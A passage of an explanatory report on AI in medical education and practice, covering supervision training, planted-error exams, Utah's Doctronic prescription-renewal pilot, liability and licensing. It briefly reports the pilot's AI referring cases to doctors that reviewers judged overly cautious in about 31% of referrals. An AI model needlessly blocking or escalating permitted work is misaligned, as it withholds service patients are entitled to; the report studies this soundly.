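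Raka and colleagues give a psychological reason for the same order. People learn material better when they produce it than when they only review it, which psychologists call the generation effect. A student who writes a note has to decide what matters and how the findings fit together. In an AI's draft, those decisions are already made, and the draft reads so smoothly that a student can easily approve it without thinking them through.

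Hospitals have a strong incentive to bring in AI scribes early. Raka and colleagues cite a study of 8,581 clinicians at five academic centers, in which those who adopted a scribe saved an average of 13 minutes in the records system per eight hours of scheduled time, while residents saved 94 minutes. In a Yale pilot with 47 trainees, mental workload scores fell from 56.3 to 43.3 after two months. But according to Raka and colleagues, no study has measured whether trainees catch errors in the notes they sign, or whether they still learn the reasoning that writing notes used to teach.

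Others want AI throughout training. In DHInsights' *How AI is redefining the role of critical thinking in medical education* (2026), Fortune Mhlanga, a dean at Meharry Medical College, argues for teaching students data science from their first day, because every physician will work with AI throughout their career. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* goes further, arguing that doctors strengthen their diagnostic reasoning by reviewing, confirming and overriding an AI's suggestions. This could work if doctors later find out whether they or the AI was right, and the paper does include reflection on outcomes. But on a busy ward, a resident may move to another unit before the outcome is known. A resident who wrongly overrides an AI and never learns of the mistake may just become more confident.

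Keeping students away from AI is also difficult. In the Indian review that Deccan Herald cites, about 60% of students named chatbots as a primary way of learning. Nor does avoiding AI teach students how to use it. *Current Landscape of Generative AI Use as a Search Engine*, a survey of resident physicians in Japan, found that they used generative AI little and knew too little about it, especially those who didn't use it at all. People who know more may be more willing to use it, but the survey gives no reason to think residents learn about it by waiting.

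A school can partly reconcile the two sides by teaching students about AI in the first week while forbidding them to use it to write their notes. Hackensack Meridian School of Medicine in New Jersey does roughly this. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *‘Clinical reasoning isn’t going away’*, the school teaches students to examine what goes into tools such as OpenEvidence and how far to trust them. But Charles Binkley, who directs AI ethics at its parent health system, says that an AI scribe should not write a student's first note.

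Wachter suggests software that makes students answer first and then critiques their answers. Bastani's high-school experiment supports the general idea, since hints did much less damage to learning than full answers. In the trial of 70 clinicians who used a customized GPT-4, answering before or after the AI made no clear difference to their accuracy on the trial's cases. But the trial didn't measure what they had learned, so it isn't strong evidence against Wachter's design.

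Nobody knows when a trainee is ready to move from writing notes to editing an AI's. Raka and colleagues don't answer this question, and say that schools have no standard for judging whether a trainee has learned to write a note. Instead of setting a date for the move, a residency could start by requiring each trainee to write a certain number of notes without AI that an attending judges good enough.

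### What could schools stop teaching?

Medical students have little spare time, so new material has to replace something. On November 7, 2026, Wachter discussed this at the AAMC's annual meeting with Marc Triola, who oversees medical education at New York University's Grossman School of Medicine, and Karan Singhal, who leads health AI at OpenAI. According to AAMC's *As AI takes on a bigger role in medical care*, they urged school leaders to quickly change what and how they teach, and to focus on skills unique to human physicians. OpenAI would benefit if doctors left more of their other work to AI, but Wachter and Triola took the same position as Singhal.

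In his interview before the meeting, Wachter said he doesn't think students need to memorize how ten different seizure drugs work or the Krebs cycle, a series of chemical reactions that cells use to release energy. But he thinks they need to know to ask a breathless patient about swollen legs. He would also keep teaching diagnosis, "at least for now."

Wachter's examples suggest that medical schools can more safely drop facts that doctors will know they are missing. A doctor who needs the Krebs cycle can look it up, but one who doesn't know that a swollen leg matters has no reason to look it up and may never mention it to the AI, as happened with the resident's patient.

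The seizure drugs are a harder case. Suppose an AI proposes adding lacosamide for a patient who already takes carbamazepine. Both drugs act on sodium channels in nerve cells, and taking them together makes dizziness and double vision more likely. A supervising doctor can look this up in a minute, but only if they think to check whether the two drugs act in the same way. A medical school could therefore stop teaching the ten separate mechanisms, as long as it taught students that drugs with the same action often share side effects.

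Teaching "uniquely human skills" is a less useful rule. Management reasoning and communication are the usual candidates, but o1-preview scored far higher than doctors on management cases, and specialists preferred AMIE's manner with patient actors in text chats. Those results come from simulations and don't cover bedside conversation, but they make it risky to base a curriculum on guesses about what AI will never do. A better reason to teach management reasoning is that a supervisor has to recognize when a plan is good in general but wrong for this patient.

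### How much should every doctor know about the software?

In *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?*, Takahashi, von Liechti and Tarshizi (2025) want physicians to understand how developers train and evaluate AI models, and to demand performance figures from the seller before a hospital adopts one. They also want physicians to understand concept drift, which happens when the relationship between the data and the right answer changes over time. For example, a model that learned to predict deaths from an infection may overestimate them once a better drug arrives.

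Others would leave more of this to specialists. Abdulnour and colleagues think most teachers and learners can't fully evaluate an AI tool, so clinicians should concentrate on checking individual answers against guidelines, other evidence and expert opinion. Meharry's educators want doctors to be expert users of AI, not programmers. A team at the University of Texas in San Antonio built a short session for early-year students around a breast cancer screening case and deliberately avoided overly technical material. *Introduction to Fundamental AI and Ethical Considerations* describes electives and a five-year program that adds a master's degree in AI for students who want more.

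Jobs for such specialists already exist. *Curriculum and Educational Implications of AI* (Migliore), for instance, was written by a physician who directs an AI unit at NewYork-Presbyterian hospital.

A division of labor makes sense because a doctor at the bedside can't see some kinds of failure. If an update makes a tool slightly worse at reading kidney results, each doctor may notice one odd answer or none. Someone who examines thousands of answers can find the pattern, test the new version and warn everyone else. Bedside doctors still need enough training to report odd answers and understand the warnings.

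*A Case-Based Framework for Teaching Artificial Intelligence Applications in Medical Education* describes a middle option, in which students choose a real tool, such as software that reads retinal images, and write a teaching case on its purpose, how it works and what could go wrong in practice. Other students then discuss the case. The writers probably learn the most, for the same reason that Raka and colleagues give for writing notes.

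### Does the training work?

Researchers would have to train some doctors and not others, then plant errors in the advice both groups receive, to find out whether AI training helps doctors reject wrong advice. Qazi's trial in Pakistan included planted errors, but all of its doctors had taken an AI course. The course didn't fully protect them from wrong advice, though untrained doctors might have done worse.

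An older experiment outside medicine did test training. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the software fail during training later checked more of the information behind its advice, though still not all of it. The experiment was small and the participants weren't doctors, but it suggests that residents should experience planted errors in training and not just hear that AI makes mistakes.

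AI can also teach. Fazlollahi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 70 medical students to practice removing a simulated brain tumor with feedback from an AI tutor, instruction from a remote expert, or no feedback. The students with the AI tutor got the highest software-calculated expertise scores, but human raters who watched videos of the procedures found no significant difference in overall performance between the groups. The tutor may have partly taught students to do well on its own measure.

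In a smaller trial, Brügge and colleagues (2024) had 21 medical students question patients played by an LLM. Some students also received the LLM's feedback on their reasoning. After four sessions, those students were rated higher on history-taking than the others. The P value was 0.049, just below the usual cutoff of 0.05, and with so few students, one or two strong performers could account for the difference.

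An AI tutor can also give wrong feedback, and a student may then learn the mistake. *Application of an AI-enhanced interactive virtual clinical reasoning training system* describes a system that tries to limit this. It uses the LLM DeepSeek-V4 to simulate consultations for orthodontic residents, based on 90 real cases at three levels of difficulty. Three senior teachers wrote its feedback rules in advance, using mistakes that 15 residents had made in a pilot test. Each rule names the type of error and explains its cause. Writing these rules takes a lot of work, and teachers have to repeat it for each specialty.

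In some of the most promising uses, AI would give students feedback they rarely get now. Wachter says he usually has no time to watch a student interview a patient, so he judges the interview by how well the student presents the case afterwards. With the patient's permission, an AI could process a recording of the interview and comment on the student's questions. Even imperfect comments might be better than none if a teacher checks some of them.

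### Testing whether a doctor can supervise an AI

Schools that teach supervision also need to test whether students have learned it. Raka and colleagues propose exercises in which students would correct AI-written notes with planted errors, starting with obvious ones, and teachers would record which types each student missed. The planted errors should include omissions, because these are the most common error in AI-written notes. Later, students would get notes in which every fact is correct but the emphasis is wrong, such as one that mentions a swollen calf in the last line after a long paragraph on the cough. Raka and colleagues say the exercises still need testing.

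Researchers have already used planted errors in experiments, including the mammography and Pakistani trials. Turning such an experiment into an exam would be relatively easy, but scoring it fairly would be much harder. If students earn points only for finding errors, a student who rejects every AI answer gets a perfect mark. The exam also has to include correct AI answers and penalize students who reject them.

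Even that isn't enough. Suppose that an exam has 40 AI answers, half of them wrong:

| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overturned | Exam score | Right decisions per 1,000 cases, with an AI that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 30 of 40 | 710 |
| Second student | 10 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 29 of 40 | 905 |

The first student gets the higher mark but would do a lot of harm in a clinic, where the AI alone would make 900 right decisions. The second student would do slightly better than the AI alone. Examiners should therefore weight the two kinds of mistake by how often the AI is right in practice and how much harm each mistake would do.

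An exam of this size also can't measure precisely enough how often a student overturns the AI's right answers. A student who overturns one in 20 might have a true rate from about 0.1% to 25%. A student who corrects errors as well as the second student does more good than harm by reviewing this AI only if that rate is below about 5.6%. To measure a rate near 5% to within 2 percentage points, examiners would need about 450 right answers per student. That is too many for an afternoon's exam, but hospitals could get them from the records of a resident's ordinary work.

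Students are also likely to be more alert in an exam where half of the answers are wrong. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching images for a particular object missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. But an exam with a realistic error rate would have too few errors to grade anyone on. Deccan Herald cites a 2026 trial in which 6.5% of an AI's answers about heart disease contained clinically significant hallucinations. At that rate, only two or three answers in 40 would have such an error. The best compromise is probably an exam with many errors to teach students what to look for, followed by occasional planted errors in their daily work.

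Unaided tests are easier, because medicine already has them. Students take their licensing exams without AI, although most doctors pass those early in their careers. Britain's breast screening program keeps testing the people who read mammograms through a scheme called PERFORMS, in which they regularly assess sets of difficult cases with known results. Raka and colleagues suggest something similar for notes, with "AI-off" exercises throughout training. Wachter would sometimes turn the tools off for practicing clinicians too, or have the AI prompt them for their opinion before showing its answer.

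The last skill to test is calibration, which means being as confident as one's results justify. Raka and colleagues would ask trainees how sure they are that they caught every error in a note, then show them how many they caught. A resident who is always sure and often wrong is dangerous, because nobody else will check the note after the resident signs it.

Medical schools have tested calibration before, though not for AI. At University College London, Tony Gardner-Medwin introduced a marking system in the 1990s in which students chose a certainty level of 1, 2 or 3 for each answer. A right answer earned that number of marks. A wrong one earned 0 at level 1 but lost 2 marks at level 2 and 6 at level 3. A student who is 70% sure can expect 0.7 marks at level 1, 0.8 at level 2 and only 0.3 at level 3, so students can expect the most marks when they report their certainty honestly. An examiner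 could use the same system to mark decisions to accept or override an AI.

Residency programs could then decide what each resident may approve alone. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* argues for extending trust to AI tools one task at a time, as teachers already do with trainees. The same approach would suit the people who supervise the tools. A resident who reliably corrects notes from routine visits could sign those alone, while an attending continued to check notes from emergencies or from visits with several people talking, where AI scribes make more mistakes.

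## Can an AI prescribe without a doctor, and who answers for its mistakes?

Senior doctors let a resident do a task alone once the resident has done it well under supervision. In January 2026, Utah began testing a similar arrangement with Doctronic, whose software renews existing prescriptions. Under their agreement, a doctor approves every renewal at first. In the final phase, the software would send most renewals to the pharmacy without a doctor ever seeing them. Seven months after the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare, the pilot was still in its first phase, so the AI had conditional permission to prescribe alone but had not yet done so.

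### What Utah agreed to

Utah is short of doctors. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic said that all but five counties had too few primary care physicians in at least some areas. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that an Intermountain Health executive expected up to 40% of today's healthcare providers to retire by 2035.

State officials and Doctronic signed the agreement in October 2025 and announced it on January 6, 2026. The agreement, still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), lists 192 drugs, none of them controlled substances. They include common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a dose.

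Patients prove who they are through an outside identity service and upload a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and the drug, then checks Surescripts, a network that shows which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise, the AI asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests the patient should have had. It refers the case to a doctor if the answers conflict or fall outside the guidelines. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

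Under the original agreement, a doctor reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and doctors review all of them afterwards. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The state has since tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now moves past this step separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group have been filled and the office has approved. If the groups are the nine drug classes in the agreement, doctors will review 2,250 renewals in advance instead of 250, and a problem with blood thinners will be much easier to notice than if those renewals were mixed in with hundreds for allergy pills.

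To allow this, Utah's licensing division promised not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice against these renewals, and it relaxed some telehealth rules. It also promised not to discipline a doctor who was only "the named prescriber" on a renewal and had no direct contact with the patient. Patients kept their right to sue. If someone sues the state over Doctronic's work, Doctronic has to cover the cost.

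### What the reviewing doctors found

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor reviewed these cases and usually found the renewal appropriate, so at least one doctor approved 97% of the AI's recommendations. The AI sent the remaining 28% of cases to doctors, who judged 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

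At these rates, the AI would make 720 recommendations per 1,000 requests, including about 22 that neither doctor would approve without more information. In the later phases, it would send those 22 straight to the pharmacy.

Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. If there were 250 requests, the reviewers would have judged 180 recommendations, and the true agreement rate could plausibly be between 86% and 94%.

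The 97% figure is also inflated, because the second doctor reviewed only recommendations that the first had not approved. The second review could therefore only raise the total. Second doctors sided with the AI in about two-thirds of these cases. If they had also reviewed the 91% that the first doctors approved, they would probably have questioned some of those. Slides from the State of Utah report that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a good result for the AI, but it also shows that a single doctor's approval is a rough standard.

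The reviewers, Doctronic's own doctors, judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis of kidney disease, the AI could recommend the renewal, the doctor could approve it, and the case would count as agreement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists other information that pharmacy records may not show, such as recent blood tests, a pregnancy, or a hospital's decision to stop a drug.

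Even perfect agreement would provide little evidence about rare injuries. If one renewal in 2,000 seriously harmed someone, the chance of at least one such injury would be about 12% in 250 renewals and 46% in 1,250. The software could easily pass both early phases without a serious incident, then cause about 500 serious injuries in its next million renewals.

The Doctronic agreement specified which rates to measure but set no pass marks. Utah later set strict pass marks for Legion Health, which renews mental health medication. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on Legion's first 250 requests, which allows four disagreements, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which allows nine. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would both fall short of these thresholds.

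But if doctors agree with each other only about nine times in ten, an AI can't easily reach a 98% pass mark by being right. A company could reach it by having its AI refer every difficult case, which would be safe but not very useful, or by using reviewers who rarely object.

### The Licensing Board's objection

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They said they had learned of it only after it began, and that renewing a prescription means reassessing the patient. The Utah Department of Commerce declined the next day, saying a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That was a reasonable answer for current patients, but not for the later phases, when the AI would act before a doctor reviewed the refill.

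The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argued in its May memorandum that ordinary renewals are often less careful than the Board implied. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little attention to each one. In Utah, a pharmacist can give a 30-day emergency refill of many drugs without a doctor's approval. The office admitted that the comparison has limits, because a pharmacist may know the patient and because doctors most need a patient's past results when treating long-term illness.

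The office also argued that full medical records matter less here because the drug list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is unconvincing because the list includes metformin, levothyroxine and spironolactone, and doctors routinely order blood tests for patients taking them. The same memorandum proposed requiring blood tests for some drugs on the list, including the diuretic chlorthalidone and the blood thinner apixaban.

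The office's other proposals were more useful. Before each refill of a blood thinner, the AI would ask about bleeding and planned surgery, and it would send the case to a doctor if the patient answered yes to any question. The office wanted Doctronic to encourage patients to share their medical records or accept a free video visit, though patients could refuse both. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms, from Doctronic's list. The list no longer includes flecainide or butalbital, a sedative that can cause dependence and is used in some headache pills.

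### Mello's assessment and what has changed since

Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, assessed the pilot in *JAMA Health Forum* in March 2026. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she found the safeguards meaningful but the pre-launch evidence limited. Doctronic's proposal had relied on a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its AI and the doctors chose matching treatments 99.2% of the time. Choosing a treatment for a new complaint is different from noticing that an existing treatment no longer suits the patient. Mello also pointed out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for checkups, and that these checkups would happen less often if an AI renewed the prescriptions.

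Her other concern was "scope creep," in which a company changes or expands its tool after approval with less scrutiny than the original received. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, and his co-founder Matt Pavelle hoped to add injectable drugs once the system had proved safe. The 91% agreement rate would not apply to a retuned system, which doctors would need to review again.

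When Mello wrote, there was no plan for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one, published the five-month results and formed a working group with the Board. In October 2026, it announced three more healthcare pilots and a network of outside evaluators. The first 12 months of Doctronic's agreement ended that month, and the state said in its published answers that continuing would require a new decision.

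By then, Utah had also allowed Nolla's acne app to write a patient's first prescription, whereas Doctronic can only renew existing ones. But Nolla's agreement sets numerical pass marks and requires two doctors to approve each prescription in the first phase.

### Renewing a familiar drug and choosing an untested combination

Renewing a blood pressure drug such as lisinopril, which millions of people use, is a fairly good task to give to an AI. If the dose has become too strong, the patient may feel dizzy and can confirm the problem with a home blood pressure cuff. The drug's effect wears off within days of stopping it. Detailed guidelines also let doctors say fairly precisely what a correct renewal would be.

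Doing nothing also has risks, because a patient who runs out of lisinopril may have high blood pressure for months, which raises the risk of a stroke. The Utah memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because people don't take their medicines as prescribed. But many of those people forget their pills, can't afford them or don't want them, so easier renewals could prevent only some of the deaths.

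Even lisinopril can cause harm that patients don't notice. It can raise potassium in the blood without symptoms until the heart rhythm changes, and it can permanently injure a fetus. The AI therefore has to ask about pregnancy every time and needs access to recent blood tests.

An untested combination of cancer drugs is far riskier. Some drugs permanently damage the heart or nerves, and a patient who spends two months on a useless combination may become too sick to try another. No guideline specifies the right combination. Harm is also hard to recognize, because a patient who dies from the treatment may appear to have died from the cancer. In the myeloma trial of venetoclax, only a comparison with patients on a placebo revealed the extra deaths.

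Utah's phases also depend on repetition. After doctors have reviewed 250 renewals of similar drugs, they have some idea how the AI will handle the next one. In rare cancers, nearly every patient may receive a different combination of drugs, so 250 approved plans would tell doctors much less about the 251st. Even if an AI has qualified to renew lisinopril without a doctor, that doesn't show it can choose cancer drugs without one. Doctors can check a cancer plan for interactions and unsuitable doses, but they have no well-tested treatment to compare it with.

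### Who may prescribe

In the United States, each state decides who may prescribe, and federal law requires a prescription from a licensed practitioner. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived the legal requirements. However, Utah can waive only its own requirements, and Holland & Knight note that the federal prescription requirement still applies.

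Utah puts a licensed doctor's name on every renewal. If no doctor approved a renewal individually, the state attributes it to the doctor who approved the protocol the AI follows. No court appears to have ruled on whether this satisfies federal law. The sponsor of a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 evidently thought the law needed clarifying. The bill would let an AI count as a prescriber if both the state and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized it.

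### When software is a medical device

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions. To qualify, the software must not analyze medical images or signals. It must give its recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the reasons for them instead of relying mainly on the software.

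The exemption is therefore meant for software whose answers a supervisor can check. OpenEvidence could plausibly qualify, because doctors can check its references. An AI that sends a prescription straight to a pharmacy would have trouble qualifying, because no professional reviews its recommendation first. Nolla's app also analyzes photos of the patient's face.

The Associated Press reports that the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene in Utah. This lets the pilot continue, but it is not FDA clearance or approval, which normally requires a company to submit evidence about its product. A future commissioner could take a different view.

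### How malpractice law treats AI advice

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice usually has to show that the care was worse than a reasonably competent doctor would have provided, and that this caused an injury. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen applied this standard to AI advice. Suppose the standard treatment is drug A, but an AI recommends drug B for an unusual patient. A doctor who gives drug A would probably not be liable, even if drug B would have worked better, but one who follows the AI and harms the patient may be liable for departing from standard care.

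The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. That would prevent some reckless treatment but waste the AI's advice in the unusual cases where it is most valuable. This incentive could change if using AI becomes part of standard care, because ignoring it might then count as negligence.

Jurors may already judge a doctor more harshly for wrongly disagreeing with an AI. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, people acting as jurors considered a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI had spotted the bleeding, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. A doctor who fears being sued might therefore accept an AI's answer despite doubts. This would prevent some harmful overrides, but also some of the corrections that make a supervisor useful.

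It is less clear when a patient can sue the company behind the AI. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product under product liability law. Makers of drugs and devices can often defend themselves by showing that they warned the patient's doctor about a risk, but that defense makes little sense if no doctor was involved. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Mello said that courts had not worked out who is responsible, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet."

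According to the Utah memorandum, Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for medical malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The state now forbids companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to carry insurance that covers the AI or to insure themselves. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI.

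### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems, including many medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

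The EU AI Act bases the human oversight a system needs on its risks, its autonomy and how people use it. It doesn't require a person to approve every decision, so for some tasks it could be enough for a doctor to monitor the system and step in when needed. In 2022, the company Oxipit obtained European certification for software that reports on healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist. Prescribing is more restricted, because EU medicines law defines a prescription as something issued by a qualified professional.

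A new EU directive also explicitly treats software as a product for liability purposes. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An injured patient will still have to show that the software was defective, but won't have to argue that software is a product.

China has a much simpler rule. Its 2022 regulations on online medical care require the treating doctor to write the prescription personally and forbid the use of AI to generate prescriptions automatically. This makes it clear who is responsible, but it prevents China's online clinics from running a trial like Utah's. It also can't guarantee that a busy doctor thinks carefully before signing.

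### Should an AI have a medical license?

In May 2026, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed in *JAMA* that regulators license clinical AI. Wachter and Emanuel publicly disagreed with each other that August about whether doctors should keep supervising AI, so support for licensing doesn't depend on a particular view on supervision.

Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania has also called for licensing. He told the Associated Press in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that a machine had now in effect received a medical license. Utah's agreements resemble a restricted license. Each lets a named system do particular tasks under decreasing supervision, and the state can end the agreement at any time.

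A general license could work better than separate deals with each company. Regulators could set the same tests for every company, publish the results and require injury reports for every licensed system. They could also license a system for one task, such as renewing blood pressure prescriptions, without letting it diagnose chest pain.

One objection is that medical exams were designed for people. A doctor who passes has also spent years with patients and knows more than the exam tests, whereas an AI can pass without having treated anyone. Examiners could give an AI thousands of written cases in a day, but its score, like the comparisons between AI and doctors, would not measure what happens to patients. To be 95% confident that an AI seriously harms fewer than one patient in 1,000, regulators would need to follow about 3,000 patients and find no serious harm. A license would therefore need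 a long supervised stage after the exam, as a doctor's does.

Software also changes faster than doctors do. A company can replace the underlying model overnight, and the new version may be worse at some tasks. If every update had to pass a full exam again, patients might wait months for a correction. Regulators could require a shorter set of tests after small changes and a new supervised stage after large ones, but they would first have to decide which changes count as large.

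Disciplining an AI would also be different from disciplining a doctor. When a state suspends a doctor, the doctor's patients can usually find another. Suspending an AI that renews prescriptions for a million people could leave many of them without medicine, so regulators might hesitate even when they had good reason to act. They would need a backup plan before that many patients depended on the AI. An AI also can't pay a fine or worry about its reputation, so any penalty would have to fall on the company behind it.

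A state license could duplicate the FDA's work or conflict with it. If each state set its own test, large companies would have a big advantage over small ones. It would make more sense for the FDA to test the software once and for states to decide which tasks it may do and how much supervision it needs. Congress might still have to change the federal rule on prescribers.

### The doctor whose name is on the prescription

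Utah promises in its published answers that there will be "an accountable practitioner behind every order." This is reasonable in the first phase, because a doctor sees each case and can refuse it, but much less so in the last phase. Suppose a doctor is the named prescriber for 5,000 renewals a month and reviews 5% of them, or 250. If 3% of all the renewals are inappropriate, the doctor will see only seven or eight of the 150 bad ones but will be the named prescriber for all of them.

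The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of position a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the company that built it.

Utah has dealt with only part of this problem. The state recognizes that a doctor who is merely named as the prescriber can't check every renewal, and has promised not to discipline such a doctor, but an injured patient could still sue. Doctors in the first phase could also end up answering for renewals they couldn't properly check if they have to approve them too fast. A doctor who approves 60 renewals an hour has one minute for each, which may be enough to read the AI's summary but not to find out what it omitted.

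Doctors should answer for what they could control. A doctor who helped write the AI's protocol should answer for a dangerous rule in it, such as one that allows lisinopril to be renewed without asking about pregnancy. A doctor who read a case and ignored an obvious warning should answer for that too. But if the software misread the label on a pill bottle and no doctor saw the case, the company should be responsible, because it built the software, profits from it and can correct the mistake for every patient at once.

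If doctors were liable only when they overruled the AI, they could protect themselves by agreeing with everything, and their supervision would be worthless. It would be better to make the company compensate any patient injured by a negligent or defective renewal, whether or not a doctor approved it. The company would then have a financial reason to give its doctors enough time and information to do the job. The licensing board could separately examine whether a doctor had both.

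## What work would remain for doctors?

If AI renews most prescriptions and makes many diagnoses, doctors will spend their time on other work. Medical organizations, well-known doctors and investors disagree about what that work will be. Nearly all of them have a professional or financial interest in the answer, so their reasons deserve more attention than their predictions.

### What the different sides expect

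In August 2026, the AMA published a framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, that keeps doctors central to care. It lists five lasting responsibilities: maintaining trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgment, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing technology, and advancing the profession, which includes training new doctors. The AMA says it isn't trying to preserve every task doctors do today. It argues that someone has to fit the evidence to each patient's circumstances and goals and take responsibility for the decision, which technology alone can't do.

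The framework cites no studies, and its organizers had largely settled the conclusion in advance. In its agenda for a May meeting, the Digital Medicine Society (2026), which worked on the framework with the AMA, set the goal of defining doctors' "enduring, non-delegable responsibilities," so the meeting was unlikely to conclude that doctors have none. The AMA also represents doctors' financial interests, and in *A Shared Roadmap for Defining the Physician's Role* it asks policymakers and insurers to support "physician-led care."

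The American College of Physicians (ACP) sets firmer limits on AI. In 2024 it said that AI should complement doctors' decisions, not replace them, according to I.M. Matters' *ACP outlines recommended policies for use of AI in medicine*. Epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026) reports that the ACP's new position paper allows autonomous AI only rarely, for simple, low-risk decisions, and only if a clinician can step in. Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) gives some of the reasons: AI can't be accountable to patients, appreciate their values over time, or form a therapeutic relationship with them. ACP (2026) reports 163,000 members, who are internists, related specialists and students. Many of them make their living from diagnosis and drug treatment, where AI has done best in tests.

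Wachter expects two tiers of care. In Tradeoffs' *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026), he compares AI care to coach class, which is safe and convenient but not very personal. AI would handle most care for diabetes and blood pressure, and people who could afford it would pay to see a doctor. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* describes his highest tier as doctors aided by AI. But Wachter also told Tradeoffs that people who pay more may get "no greater clinical outcomes," so the upper tier might only be more pleasant.

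Wachter and his hosts discuss another problem with the air travel comparison on Smith's podcast *AI and Healthcare*. The people with the most complicated medical needs often have the least money, so they would end up in coach. Wachter may have a stake in the question, since he runs a department of doctors, is selling a book on the subject, and sits on the board of a large malpractice insurer.

The cardiologist Eric Topol hopes that AI will take over paperwork and give doctors more time to talk to patients and examine them. He has argued this since his 2019 book *Deep Medicine*, so his reputation partly depends on it. But in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (2026), he also warns that managers may fill the time with more visits, and he wants doctors to bargain collectively to prevent this.

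He is right to worry. AI scribes save 13 minutes in eight hours. If visits last 20 minutes, that is enough to give each patient about half a minute more, or to cover most of one extra visit. Wachter told Tradeoffs that a hospital might well choose the extra visit.

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and the Khoslas, who argued against keeping doctors in the loop, expect AI to do most of the cognitive work. Southwick (2026) reports in *Ezekiel Emanuel* that Topol replied that this "remains unproven." Emanuel would still keep doctors who can work without computers during a power failure or cyberattack, and he expects empathy to matter more. Turken (2026), in *AI replacing doctors is not the point of AI in medicine*, thinks patients could direct much of their own care, with doctors handling risky procedures and judgments that depend on being physically present.

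Turken founded a company that makes an AI health agent. Sharma, in *Insights from Anjana Sharma, MD, MAS*, suggests that the Khoslas' stake in autonomous medical AI may be the strongest possible conflict of interest.

### Which tasks need a doctor?

A task may stay with people because AI can't do it, because AI does it worse, or because patients don't want AI to do it. Better software and robots could change what AI can do, but they won't help much if patients simply want a person.

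AI mostly can't perform physical examinations or procedures. AMIE, for example, has questioned patients quite well by text, but it can't feel a swollen abdomen. In The New York Times' *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question*, the neurologist Lee Schwamm says that a chatbot can use only the data it is given and can't extract information from a patient itself, which is too strong given how well AMIE has questioned patients.

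This protects human jobs in general more than doctors' jobs. Akhil Narang and colleagues (2021) had eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scan the hearts of 240 patients, following software instructions for moving the probe. Specialists judged nearly 99% of the scans good enough to assess the size of the heart's main pumping chamber. Wachter asked Smith whether someone with less training and lower pay could do colonoscopies with AI's help. He doesn't expect AI to replace surgeons soon, and surgery would be much harder to hand over because a surgeon may have to deal with sudden bleeding.

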